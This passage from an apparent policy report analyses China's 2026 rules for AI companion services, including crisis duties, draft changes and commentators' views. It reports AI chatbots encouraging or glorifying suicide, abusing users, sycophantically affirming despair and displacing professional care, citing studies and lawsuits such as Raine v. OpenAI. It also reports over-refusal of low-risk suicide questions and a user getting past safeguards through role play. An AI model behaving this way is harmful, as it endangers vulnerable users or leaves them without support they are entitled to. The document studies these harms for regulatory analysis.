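All of this depends on the provider knowing that the user is a minor. Article 14 requires providers to take effective measures to identify minors and to switch them to minors' mode once they are identified. A month after the Measures took effect, 新京报 (2026) reported in *AI陪伴新规满月* that a girl in her last year of junior secondary school had three adult accounts and one minor's account on the same companion app. If she were in crisis on an adult account, her parents would get no alert under Article 14. The provider would call whoever was listed as the emergency contact, if anyone.

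The protection for older users is much weaker. Article 15 requires providers to guide them in healthy use, display safety risks prominently and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help with the service. It adds no crisis procedure, so Article 13 protects an 80-year-old who talks about suicide in the same way as a 30-year-old.

The special rules depend only on age. 董 and 汪 criticise this and propose that regulators also consider a person's mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. Under the Measures, an adult who tells the companion about a recent stay in a psychiatric hospital gets no extra safeguards unless they show extreme emotion or one of the higher triggers applies. The proposal would cover some of the people most at risk, but providers would have to collect or infer very sensitive information.

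### What changed between the draft and the final text

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details at registration | Minors and older users: Article 11 | All users: Article 12 |
| What the provider looks for | The user's emotions and dependence on the service: Article 11 | Safety risks facing the user: Article 13 |
| Extreme emotion | "Necessary measures" to intervene: Article 11 | Soothing content that encourages help-seeking: Article 13 |
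| High-risk tendencies | Preset reply templates and ways to get professional help: Article 11 | No separate level |
| Suicide or self-harm | Human takeover, plus contact with guardian or emergency contact: Article 11 | Help or other intervention, plus contact with guardian or emergency contact: Article 13 |
| Property | Threats to property treated as a high-risk tendency: Article 11; contact for older users: Article 13 | Intervention and contact for any user with a major loss: Article 13 |
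| Alerts to minors' guardians | In real time: Article 12 | No mention of real time: Article 14 |
| Older users in danger | Notice to emergency contact; psychological or emergency help: Article 13 | No separate crisis duty |
| Reporting to authorities | Required if a user presents a major safety hazard: Article 23 | No equivalent duty |

The most noticeable change is that human takeover, in which a member of staff replaces the chatbot, is no longer compulsory. The regulators also removed it from the list of safety assessment topics, which suggests that the change was deliberate. Providers may still use takeover as one of their "necessary measures", but whether it should have remained compulsory is disputed.

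The final text reduces the draft's three levels of response to two. The draft's middle level covered high-risk tendencies, meaning signs of a threat to the user's life, health or property without an explicit statement about suicide. At that level, the provider had to send soothing replies from preset templates and give the user ways to reach professional help. The final text instead requires soothing replies at the lower level, when a user shows extreme emotion, and drops the reference to professionals. Providers therefore no longer have to give ways to reach professional help to a user who hints at suicide without saying anything clear.

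Losing the templates may matter less. A fixed reply is predictable and easy to inspect, but it can seem cold to someone who has just confided in a character they know well. Providers can still write templates.

The wider collection of emergency contacts fixed a gap in the draft, which required providers to reach the contacts of any user who explicitly raised suicide but to collect those details only from minors and older people. Providers might have had no number to call for most adults. However, older users lost some protections in the final version. The draft would have required providers to notify an older user's emergency contact of any danger to the user's life, health or property, a lower threshold than the final Article 13 sets, and to give older users a channel to psychological or emergency help.

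Under the draft, if a user presented a "major safety hazard", the provider would have had to restrict, suspend or end the service for that user, keep records and report to the authorities. The draft didn't define the term, so the rule might have covered a suicidal user, who would then have lost access to the companion and been reported to the authorities. Article 24 of the final text concerns major risks in the service itself and requires the provider to act and keep records, but not to report. The 2023 rules on generative AI still require providers to report users who use a service for illegal activities. Suicide is not an offence in China, so that duty would not normally apply to a user in crisis.

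### One evening with a companion

In this invented conversation, a 29-year-old woman has used a companion app for several months and has named her sister as her emergency contact.

At ten past eight, she writes that work has been awful, she is tired and she can't be bothered to cook. This is low mood, so neither level of Article 13 applies. The provider still has to watch for risks, but the companion may just chat about her day.

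Suppose a user has been crying for an hour and says that she hates herself and can't calm down. The provider should treat this as extreme emotion, so its next reply has to soothe her and encourage her to seek help, perhaps by suggesting that she call her sister. The provider has no duty to call the sister itself, and doing so at this stage would be hard to reconcile with the privacy condition in Article 13.

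At twenty to ten she writes that everyone would be better off without her. This is a warning sign but not a clear statement that she will harm herself, so the lower level probably still applies. The draft's middle level would have entitled her to information about professional help at this point. Under the final text, the companion must keep soothing her and encouraging her to seek help. The Measures do not require it to ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide, but it should, because her answer may decide which level applies.

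Article 18 requires providers to remind a user who has been on the app for two hours without a break to watch their usage time, with no exception for a crisis. A pop-up telling a user in crisis to take a break could feel like a dismissal. The article also allows the reminder to come within the conversation, so the AI companion can gently mention the time and ask whether someone could come over.

Fifteen minutes later, she replies that she has decided to end her life tonight and has everything ready. On the better reading of Article 13, this counts as a life-threatening situation even though she hasn't yet acted. The provider must now intervene, for example by giving her a crisis line and urging her to call an ambulance, and must promptly contact her sister. Soothing replies alone are no longer enough. The draft would also have required a member of staff to take over the conversation.

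She then writes "goodnight" and asks to close the chat. Article 19 requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, so the companion may not keep her talking, even for her own good. The provider must still keep trying to reach her sister after the chat ends.

If the same user were 15, the service could not legally have given her a virtual boyfriend or mother. Her guardian might have received an alert at 9:00 and would have to receive a call by 10:25.

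### What the text does not settle

The Measures do not define "extreme emotion", "clearly" or "major property loss", although these terms determine whether a provider sends the user a supportive message or phones a relative. Two careful providers could reasonably respond differently to the same conversation. Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Economic Information Daily that supporting standards for the Measures still need to be developed. A standard could at least give worked examples for each level.

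Article 13 also requires providers to send the soothing reply and contact a relative promptly, but it sets no time limit for either. Delaying the reply by even one message is hard to justify, since the chatbot answers at once anyway. Contacting a relative takes longer if staff check the conversation first, and a small company may have nobody on duty overnight to do this. An automatic text message would be faster, but the relative might not see it until morning.

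Neither version names a hotline. Providers could easily include China's national psychological support line, 12356, in their replies, but Article 13 does not require them to do so or to check that the number they give is correct.

The rules do not require providers to call the police or an ambulance. Such a call could count as a "necessary measure", and would be the obvious one when a user is already injured. But the provider may not know where the user is, because Article 12 mentions age and an emergency contact but no address, and an identity card number doesn't show a person's current location. The emergency contact may be the only person who can tell rescuers where to go.

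The largest gap in the rules is what a provider must do when the contact doesn't answer. Article 13 requires the provider to contact that person promptly, but it is unclear whether one unanswered call is enough. The word "contact" suggests reaching the person, which no provider can guarantee. Article 12 provides for only one guardian or contact, so there may be no second number to try. The provider still has a separate duty to intervene, which is a good reason to call the emergency services when nobody answers. A provider would be wise to set out in its Article 9 contingency plan how often to call, how long to wait and who makes the decision.

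## Three views of the rules

Hardly anyone who has commented on the Measures defends chatbots that encourage suicide or insult their users. Commentators disagree about how far the state should go beyond banning them. Some think that emotional attachment makes users vulnerable and that the state should protect them. Others share this aim but find the rules too thin or vague to achieve it. A third group objects that the rules would reduce privacy, add compliance work or deprive users of emotional support.

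Several of the people below hold parts of more than one of these views. Some of the sharpest criticism concerns only the draft, and regulators later dropped or narrowed several of the clauses that critics had targeted.

### The state should protect attached users

The government's formal statement of purpose is very general. According to Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a CAC official said the Measures aim to promote the sound development of human-like services, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. On the day the Measures took effect, Xinhua (2026) described them more simply as aimed at curbing emotional dependency.

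When the draft came out, Li Qiangzhi, a deputy director at a policy institute of the government research body CAICT, explained it more fully in an official commentary. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises the commentary. Li named three goals: upholding human dignity, preventing addiction and dependence, and protecting life and safety. He also cited a State Council policy that calls for faster development of companion AI. The official position is therefore that people should have these products, and that providers should keep users from becoming dependent on them.

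Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who heads the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told China News Weekly that emotional investment in these services easily leads to psychological dependence, according to Sixth Tone. She said users' social skills then decline, especially their ability to resolve emotional conflicts and build deep relationships. On this account, dependence should worry regulators because it can harm users even if the companion never sends a cruel message. Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, makes a similar point about teenagers in an interview with 钟. He argues that they should learn to accept disagreement, refusal and uncertainty from real people, and that a virtual friend that adjusts to their needs gives them distorted expectations.

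Liu Shuliang and Chen Xi (2026), in *警惕AI陪伴成为情绪刚需*, doubt that it helps adults much to know they are talking to software. Their example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a therapist by matching keywords. His secretary had watched him write it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. If people become attached this easily, a notice that they are talking to AI will do little to stop them.

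Chen Zihan writes in 法治日报 that the Measures extend China's regulation of AI to the relationship between a person and a machine. China's early statutes regulated the data, algorithms and networks that AI needs, and later rules regulated what it generates.

Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) gives the most developed defence of this approach. Xin, a researcher at Fudan University, compares the Chinese draft with the companion-chatbot laws of New York and California. In her account, a chatbot that remembers the user and never tires or disagrees comes to seem human, so the user trusts it and confides more. In time the user stops testing those feelings against anyone else's, which research she cites calls "emotional solipsism". The company can then exploit what the user has confided, and the chatbot can steer the user towards longer and more intense use. Extreme feelings may also grow because no real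 relationship corrects them. People who are already lonely, anxious or under social pressure are most at risk.

Xin argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and its user as a rational person who can decide how close to get to it. They require companies to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and to respond to suicide and self-harm, and otherwise rely on lawsuits after the harm. She calls this procedural defence. The Chinese approach, which she calls positive regulation, treats users as members of families and a society. It therefore covers the service's design and training data, and brings in relatives when a user is in danger, so that the state takes on risks each user would otherwise face alone.

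Addiction is one of her main examples. California's bill originally required companies to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the evidence of addiction was too weak to justify government intervention, and legislators removed the clause.

The final text weakens part of Xin's comparison. Her main evidence on crises was the draft's three-level response, which the regulators cut back. They also dropped a ban on imitating an older user's relatives, though they added fines and banned virtual partners and relatives for minors. The American laws are now stricter on one point, since both require referral to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline and Article 13 does not. California's law also gives an injured user a specific right to sue, while the Measures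 rely mainly on officials for enforcement.

Xin writes that the effectiveness of both approaches is still untested, and she does not claim that the Chinese one works better. She also writes that providers with a duty to watch over users will find it hard to respect their autonomy. She raised this problem again in her August 2026 interview with Legal Affairs Reference, after the Measures had taken effect.

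### The aim is right but the rules are thin

In the same interview, Xin said the principles behind the Measures still had to be turned into auditable product-design requirements. Other supporters of the Measures have been more specific about what is missing.

董 and 汪 judge the final text against what they call precision regulation, an idea borrowed from finance. They want strict rules for dangerous services and vulnerable people, and light rules for the rest. Where safety and growth truly conflict, they would put safety first. They complain that although Article 3 provides for regulation by category and risk level, the later articles do too little to put this into practice. They also criticise the vague term "emotional interaction" and the Measures' criteria for who counts as vulnerable or as a provider.

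The Measures base special protection on age alone. Under China's Civil Code, whether a person can make binding decisions depends on both age and mental condition, and the EU's AI Act also protects disabled people and those in social or economic hardship. 董 and 汪 would therefore give people with intellectual disabilities or mental-health problems their own protections, alongside minors and older users. At registration, providers would collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details from these users and help them name a "service contact". Providers would also need the service contact's consent before offering them emotional companionship.

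Collecting these details would change little, because Article 12 already requires a guardian or emergency contact for every user. The consent rule would be a major change, because a woman with depression might need her brother's permission to use a companion app. 董 and 汪 say the contact should receive warnings and help with decisions, and should not control access to the service, but their proposed wording requires the provider to obtain consent. The clause needs rewording to match their intent.

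To identify vulnerable users, they propose a risk test before anyone can switch on functions such as a customised romantic partner or immersive role play. They model it on the suitability check financial firms carry out before selling a risky investment. A provider would use age verification, a standard questionnaire and signs in the user's behaviour, along with a medical report if the user offers one. If the report and the test disagreed, the provider would take the more cautious view. It would test again if the user's behaviour changed markedly.

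The result would normally limit the user's features or time rather than block access. Users could ask a human reviewer to correct it, and companies could not use it for commercial profiling or pricing. This would fill a gap, since Article 13 requires a response only when someone is already in distress or facing a serious loss. But a lonely user who wants the romantic character has a strong incentive to give whatever answers would unlock it.

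董 and 汪 also want separate duties for direct providers, which offer the service to users, and indirect providers, which supply the model, programming interface or other key technology. A direct provider designs the interaction and profits when users stay longer, so it should carry the main duties towards them. A model developer often cannot know what each app does with its model. It would have to ban manipulative uses in its contracts, watch for plainly dangerous patterns of use, and warn or cut off any app it finds unsafe. This would settle much of the doubt about what the Measures require of developers.

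Cui Jingzi is more concerned with what users can claim for themselves. In 法治日报 she argues that users should be able to turn down features that strengthen attachment. They should have a contract claim if a service wrongly cuts them off or deletes memories it had agreed to keep. If the service damages their health, they can claim under tort law, and a court should be able to order the conduct to stop before the harm grows. She would also let judges use the Measures' duties, such as identifying risks and intervening, to help decide whether a company took enough care.

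Chinese law already contains most of these remedies, but claims are hard to prove because the company holds the chat logs and the records of how it responded to warnings. In claims over personal information, the law presumes the company was at fault, but the user must still prove the harm and its cause. Cui therefore wants a clear procedure for passing logs and technical reports from regulators' investigations to the civil courts. This could greatly help a bereaved family that has never seen the conversations.

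Zheng Qinghua, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told 钟 that AI labels and the two-hour reminder form one of the Measures' three main lines of defence. Yao warns in the same article that a platform has not necessarily done its duty by installing pop-ups and a minors' mode. He would also ask whether the design draws users into longer conversations and deeper dependence, and whether the company acts effectively when it finds a risk. Judging the design takes much longer than checking for a pop-up, so a busy regulator may check only for pop-ups.

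Fan Kefeng, who is close to the standards work, accepts some of this. Fan told Economic Information Daily that the next steps should include more detailed supervision and better coordination between government departments.

### The cost in privacy, compliance and support

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2026) considered the rule on training data the draft's heaviest burden on business. Existing Chinese standards let companies train models on users' chats unless the user opts out, while the draft required each user's separate consent. Geopolitechs, also writing about the draft, thought this requirement would make the data "almost impossible to obtain".

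Singer and Sheehan called the clause a prime candidate for softening, and the regulators then limited it to sensitive personal information. The change helps general assistants more than companion apps, whose users often talk about their health and other sensitive subjects.

The regulators also narrowed the definition of a human-like service, which Singer and Sheehan had feared might cover nearly every chatbot. They removed human takeover too, which Singer and Sheehan had called "logistically complicated". It would have required even a small company to have staff ready at any hour. Singer and Sheehan also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that a stranger suddenly entering a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. His objection still partly applies to the final text, because a call from the user's mother could be just as much of a shock.

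Much of the remaining cost depends on technical standards. While the draft was being revised, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, called for submissions on an accompanying standard. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by committee member and legal scholar Hong Yanqing to define emotional interaction. A conversation would qualify if it met two of three criteria: the system recognises the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it answers in a structured empathetic style.

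Hong's test is precise, but it could discourage safeguards. A general assistant that recognised a user's distress and changed its reply would meet two criteria at once, so its maker might leave out this safeguard to stay outside the rules.

Geopolitechs also objected that the draft let parents have a provider delete their child's chat history. It gave the example of a 16-year-old who has confided in one companion for years and loses every conversation because a parent sends an email. Xin notes that the final text dropped this power. But the final text bans virtual partners for everyone under 18, so a teenager with a virtual girlfriend loses that companion even if his parents don't object.

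The privacy objection also applies to the final text. A provider has to screen everyone's private conversations to find the few users in danger, and it must also hold users' emergency contacts. People who confide in an app because nobody they know will hear about it may say less once they learn the provider can phone their family.

Cui wants stronger protection, but she warns companies against collecting too much information in the name of safety. She also thinks users should not face excessive restrictions merely for growing attached to a service, and she asks for human review of automated risk ratings. Her warning about data collection applies to the risk test that 董 and 汪 propose, which would have companies assess the mental health of people who only wanted to try a new character. 董 and 汪 recognise this danger and would have companies collect only the necessary data.

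Users who were never in danger may also lose the benefits of AI companions. Liu and Chen support the Measures, but they cite research in which companions made people less lonely, gave them a sense of support and let them express feelings without judgement. He Ziyao's *AI陪伴的“善解人意”，是慰藉还是“温柔陷阱”？* (2026), a commentary for Ziniu News, notes that some users felt a sense of loss when Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they would remove companion features. He Ziyao replies that good regulation puts up a sign beside the "tree hole", a Chinese expression for somewhere to confide secrets, rather than filling it in. For adults, this describes the text of the Measures fairly well, but it doesn't help users whose companions the companies removed altogether.

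Supporters generally concede that compliance will cost money but think the expense is worthwhile. In 崔's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Huang Wenhong of the China Center for Information Industry Development describes the rules as guardrails rather than a brake. He expects higher costs to drive out low-quality and sexually suggestive products. Bai Runxuan, an analyst at CCID Consulting, told 钟 that the industry may go through a short-term shake-out but should gain in the long run. Neither estimates the cost, which may be harder for a small company to bear than a large one, even if the small company has been more careful with its product.

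### Five points of disagreement

Five questions divide these positions, and each depends partly on facts about users, software or regulators.

1. Do the bans fit the harm? Article 8(2) covers content that an inspector can point to. Zhang Linghan and Yao worry more about months of agreeable conversation in which no single message is harmful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection in California, that the evidence of addiction was too weak, would also count against regulating that kind of dependence in China.

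2. Can a provider detect a crisis? Article 13 assumes that it can, and the test proposed by 董 and 汪 assumes that a company can also judge someone's vulnerability in advance. If detection is poor, users give up privacy and get little safety in return.

3. Who should the provider call in? The Measures rely on a guardian or emergency contact, while the two American laws rely on crisis services. Daum's objection could apply to anyone the user did not expect.

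4. Do users lose support they need? Zhang Linghan and Yao fear that companions weaken real relationships, so less use should help people to rebuild them. That is plausible for a teenager with friends at school, but less so for someone who turned to an app because there was nobody else.

5. Does enforcement bite? Xin's positive regulation needs officials who examine how a product works, and Cui wants users to be able to bring effective claims of their own. Without either, a company could add the required pop-ups and leave the rest of its product unchanged.

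## Do the bans reach the content that harms users?

Article 8(2) works best when an inspector can point to the harmful words. Researchers and lawyers have collected such replies, in which chatbots insulted users or praised a plan for suicide. They have also collected many replies that hurt people through agreement, indifference or misplaced sympathy, and these fit the wording of the ban less well.

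### What companion chatbots say

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines 35,390 excerpts of real conversations from 10,149 users of Replika, an American companion app. The excerpts come from posts and screenshots that users put on the app's main Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers drew up a list of 13 harmful behaviours while coding a sample of 2,000 excerpts, and the language model GPT-4o coded the rest. The model's agreement with the human coders was acceptable rather than high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

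Replika behaved harmfully in 29.3% of the excerpts. Verbal abuse made up 658 of the harmful instances (6.4%), or about 1.9% of all excerpts. Replies that supported, normalised or glamorised self-harm or suicide made up 304 (2.9%), or about 0.9% of all excerpts. People post exchanges that shock or amuse them and rarely the dull ones, so these shares are not rates for ordinary chats. The verbal abuse category also includes insults aimed at third parties, which fall under Article 8(1) of the Measures. The conversations date from early 2023 or before, so newer models may behave quite differently.

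Replika brushed aside the user's feelings in 13.2% of the harmful instances, a larger share than verbal abuse and self-harm combined. One user who wanted to talk about feelings received the reply "Nah, I'd rather not." That is unkind, but few people would call it verbal abuse. The ban would cover it only through the "etc." in Article 8(2), and only if a regulator thought it damaged the user's mental health. Control (6.2%) and manipulation (3.5%) fall mainly under Articles 8(5) and 8(6), which set their own conditions.

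In one example from the self-harm category, Replika asked what the user could do tomorrow as a treat, and the user answered "die". Replika told the user to enjoy the moment and say afterwards how it went. The user replied that this would be impossible if it worked, and Replika offered more encouragement. Article 8(2) should cover the exchange, because the ban doesn't depend on what a model understood. But each of Replika's messages is a stock pleasantry, so a filter would have to check the user's messages as well as the replies to catch it.

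Tests with simulated users avoid the bias in what people choose to post, but are less realistic. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with invented personas and reports that 15.2% of the app's replies were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% in some conversations with personas who had eating disorders. Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity and caring, and almost never disapproval. The app often mirrored or normalised what a persona disclosed, including self-harm, instead of steering the conversation elsewhere.

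The most recent comparison, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, covers several products. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each for Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, and the research organisation FAR.AI. Six personas, from a teenage girl to an elderly widow, talked about either suicidal thoughts or an explicit plan. The language model GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour and gave the reply a red flag for each kind it found.

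The companion apps, Replika and three Character.AI characters, averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general assistants. Five or more red flags appeared in 92.5% of conversations with Character.AI's "Therapist" and 86.7% of those with its "Bully Cheerleader", so removing openly cruel characters would leave most of the problem in place. Among general assistants, the share of conversations with five or more red flags ranged from 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82.5% for Grok 4.3. This range matters because the Measures may not cover an assistant's ordinary chat window.

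The table pairs some of the companion apps' behaviours with the nearest rule in the Measures. The legal classification is an interpretation, since Liao and colleagues did not test the apps against Chinese law.

| Behaviour of companion apps | Red flags per conversation, from suicidal thoughts to explicit plan | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Glorifying suicide, urging the user on, or giving harmful instructions | Up by 3.63 for the three together | Ban on encouraging, glorifying or hinting: Article 8(2) |
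| Agreeing with harmful beliefs | 1.91 to 2.73 | Perhaps a hint under Article 8(2), or excessive catering under Article 8(5) |
| Causing shame | 1.40 to 0.34 | Ban on damaging dignity and mental health: Article 8(2) |
| Taking the place of professional care | 2.02 to 5.77 | No direct ban; Article 13 requires encouragement to seek help |

Article 8(2) fits the first row well. Of the 240 conversations in which a persona told a companion app about a plan, 170 contained at least one of those three behaviours. But the behaviour that increased most was companions taking the place of professional care, which Article 8 doesn't mention. A companion that says "you don't need a doctor, you have me" may breach Article 13 if the user is in extreme emotion. If the user is merely unhappy, a regulator would have to argue that the reply encouraged dependence.

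Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but not the labels that GPT-5.4 gave to individual replies. Liao and colleagues accept that a single judge may favour some companies' models, and OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, one of the two safest systems in the test. The gap between the companion apps and the safest assistants is probably too large for such a bias to explain.

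Liao and colleagues tested no Chinese product, although they wrote their personas for a Singaporean setting where Mandarin is one of the languages. In July 2026, Southern Metropolis Daily tested ten Chinese apps, focusing on minors' mode and intimate role play. The most worrying reply, from the virtual father who asked a child to confide only in him, resembles what Liao and colleagues call displacing human connection. Chinese apps use different models and face stricter content rules, so the American rates of abuse and glorification may not apply to them.

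### Garcia v. Character.AI

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet, in October 2024. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin Yanyan and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on American regulation, summarises her complaint, which alleges that the boy repeatedly told the app's characters about his despair and suicidal thoughts, and that their seemingly sympathetic replies strengthened his negative beliefs. In his last conversation he spoke of coming home, by which he meant dying. The character allegedly asked him to come to her as soon as possible and called him her love.

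That reply doesn't mention death, and it would be harmless between two separated lovers. If the complaint is accurate, the reply is a good example of *anshi*, because the earlier conversation had given "home" its meaning. The complaint also objects to features that no content ban would cover, such as a "typing" signal that suggested a person was replying, and pauses and filler words that imitated human speech.

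No court decided whether the app caused the death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's published summary of court records. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Article 8(2) is instead directed at what a service says.

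The parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, and Garcia dropped the case on 15 October 2026 and cannot bring it again. The court record doesn't include the settlement terms. The company had filed for bankruptcy protection three days before Garcia dropped the case, and it is now looking for a buyer under court supervision (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

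A company can settle without a court finding it at fault, so Xin and colleagues overstate the settlement when they call it the first case over a death linked to an AI companion to end with the platform bearing substantive liability. Moen writes that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. 段 and colleagues are more careful about the 2025 ruling, which they take to show only that AI companies can't assume that "AI-generated content" is a defence to product liability.

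### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint alleges that when Adam worried about his parents blaming themselves, ChatGPT told him he did not owe them survival, and that it offered to help him write a suicide note. Those replies would count as encouraging suicide on any reading of Article 8(2).

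Xin and colleagues report that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT used the word "suicide" 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Some of those uses may come from replies that urged him to call a suicide hotline, so the count alone doesn't show that the replies were harmful. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, yet the company did not intervene.

OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam breached its terms of use by getting around its safeguards through role play and similar techniques. It also says that he had been seriously suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT and had found information on other websites. The last two points concern causation, which a Chinese court would also have to settle before awarding damages. They would matter much less to a regulator, which under the better reading of Article 8(2) needs to show only that the content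 was of a harmful kind.

The case has not gone to trial. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with eleven others in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), though the Raine family opposed this. In August another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Another case in the group includes a clearer allegation of glorification. Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts that the chatbot allegedly replied that he hadn't vanished but had "arrived", and that he "did good". The reply presents death as an achievement, which is what *meihua* means. It contains no word that an ordinary blocklist would stop.

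The evidence from China is thinner. The case of the 10-year-old girl that 董 and 汪 cite rests on media reports, with no court finding, so it can't show which words harmed her. The American lawsuits contain far more detail, though nearly all of it comes from one side.

### Would a ban on hints silence chatbots?

A provider that risks a penalty for every hint at suicide can protect itself by stopping its chatbot from discussing the subject at all. Critics of a broad ban fear that users would then lose a chance to talk. Whether that loss matters depends on how talking about suicide affects people.

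Asking people about suicide does not seem to give them the idea. Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 2,342 high-school students in New York State to a survey with or without questions about suicide, and surveyed everyone again two days later. The students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Among students who had attempted suicide before, those who had been asked appeared somewhat less suicidal than those who had not. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them. In these studies people answered researchers' questions, so the results support having a chatbot ask users directly about suicide. They don't show that months of conversation about death with a virtual partner would be safe.

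Research on the media supports distinguishing between ways of talking about suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) combined studies of news coverage and found that suicides rose by about 13% after reports of a celebrity's suicide, while general reporting on suicide had no clear effect. Their earlier study of Austrian newspapers (2010) linked repeated coverage of the same suicide to higher suicide rates, and articles about people who had considered suicide but coped with the crisis to lower rates. Researchers call the link to lower rates the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself.

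The Austrian study shows only a correlation, but randomised trials are consistent with it. In a 2022 review of those trials, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. A ban on glorifying suicide therefore has a reasonable basis, but a ban on any mention of it would also remove the stories that seem to help. Unlike newspapers, chatbots adapt each reply to a single reader. That could make both the good and the bad effects stronger, although the media studies can't measure this.

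Chatbots sometimes refuse too much. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Gemini was the least likely to answer directly and often declined even low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics. ChatGPT and Claude answered the safest questions and refused the most dangerous ones, but were inconsistent on those in between. All three systems now have newer versions, so the study is weak evidence of how common over-refusal is today.

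The parents in the Raine case make the opposite argument in their complaint. Under OpenAI's 2022 policy, Xin and colleagues write, ChatGPT had to say that it couldn't answer and end the conversation when a user brought up self-harm. From May 2024 it continued to engage, which the parents regard as a dangerous relaxation. They point out that ChatGPT still automatically refused requests for copyrighted text. A refusal would have been better for their son than replies like the ones they allege, but it would still have left him alone with the problem.

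The Measures partly address the objection. A chatbot that replies "I can't discuss this" to a user in extreme emotion would breach Article 13, because it neither soothes the user nor encourages them to seek help. Together, the two articles require a provider to talk to a suicidal user without making suicide attractive.

Current systems can do this much of the time. Liao and colleagues describe a conversation in which a general assistant responded to a persona with a plan by acknowledging the risk, asking about immediate intent, giving local crisis contacts and drawing on the persona's concern for family. The conversation had no red flags. The assistant couldn't have achieved a good result by changing the subject, because they count minimising and deflecting as harmful behaviour. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.3 red flags per conversation when personas had an explicit plan and 3.0 when they had only suicidal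 thoughts.

Even so, both of the safest assistants produced at least one red flag in almost half of their conversations. Article 8 sets no acceptable error rate, so a cautious company could still decide that it is safer to avoid discussing suicide wherever Article 13 doesn't apply. This could affect a man whose brother died by suicide, a woman who wants to talk about an attempt ten years ago, or a student writing a story about suicide. These users may not be in extreme emotion, and the Measures don't oblige a companion to discuss the subject with them. Regulators could reduce the problem by stating that direct questions, accounts of recovery and conversations about bereavement don't count as hints.

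### Single sentences and long agreement

The plaintiffs most often quote single-sentence replies, the most extreme of which would break Article 8(2), but their complaints put more emphasis on what came before those replies. A memorandum that other plaintiffs filed with the San Francisco Superior Court alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that made users psychologically dependent. It lists a memory full of intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy" (a strong tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels).

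A newer suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). They allege that ChatGPT, without prompting, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. A single message saying this would glorify suicide. But a chatbot could bring someone to the same belief through many messages about the pointlessness of school, work and ambition, none of which mentions dying.

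No court has tested these allegations, and lawyers for bereaved families have good reason to stress design because Judge Conway's ruling favoured claims about it. The simulated conversations provide some independent support for the allegations. Companion apps agreed with harmful beliefs about twice per conversation even when the persona had no plan, and a separate study found that Replika tends to mirror its users. Neither study followed real people to see whether agreement made them worse.

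The tests suggest that the pattern can develop quickly. In pilot runs of 10 to 30 turns, Liao and colleagues found that most conversations had settled into a stable course by about the fifteenth turn. A companion can therefore reinforce a user's despair within one evening, and a provider could detect this by checking that evening's conversation as a whole. Slow influence over months is much harder to detect, and it is difficult to record even in benchmarks. *AICompanionBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge companion safety, gives the judge a segment of conversation and allows only one category of harm, so a segment that combines control, manipulation and self-harm is recorded under just one of them.

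On this evidence, Article 8(2) fits the most acute moments best, because companion apps often produce the content it bans once a user has a plan. Before that, companions more typically fail by agreeing with the user that nobody cares, or by presenting themselves as a substitute for treatment. The text can cover some of these replies as hints or excessive catering, but a filter that checks one reply at a time will miss most of them.

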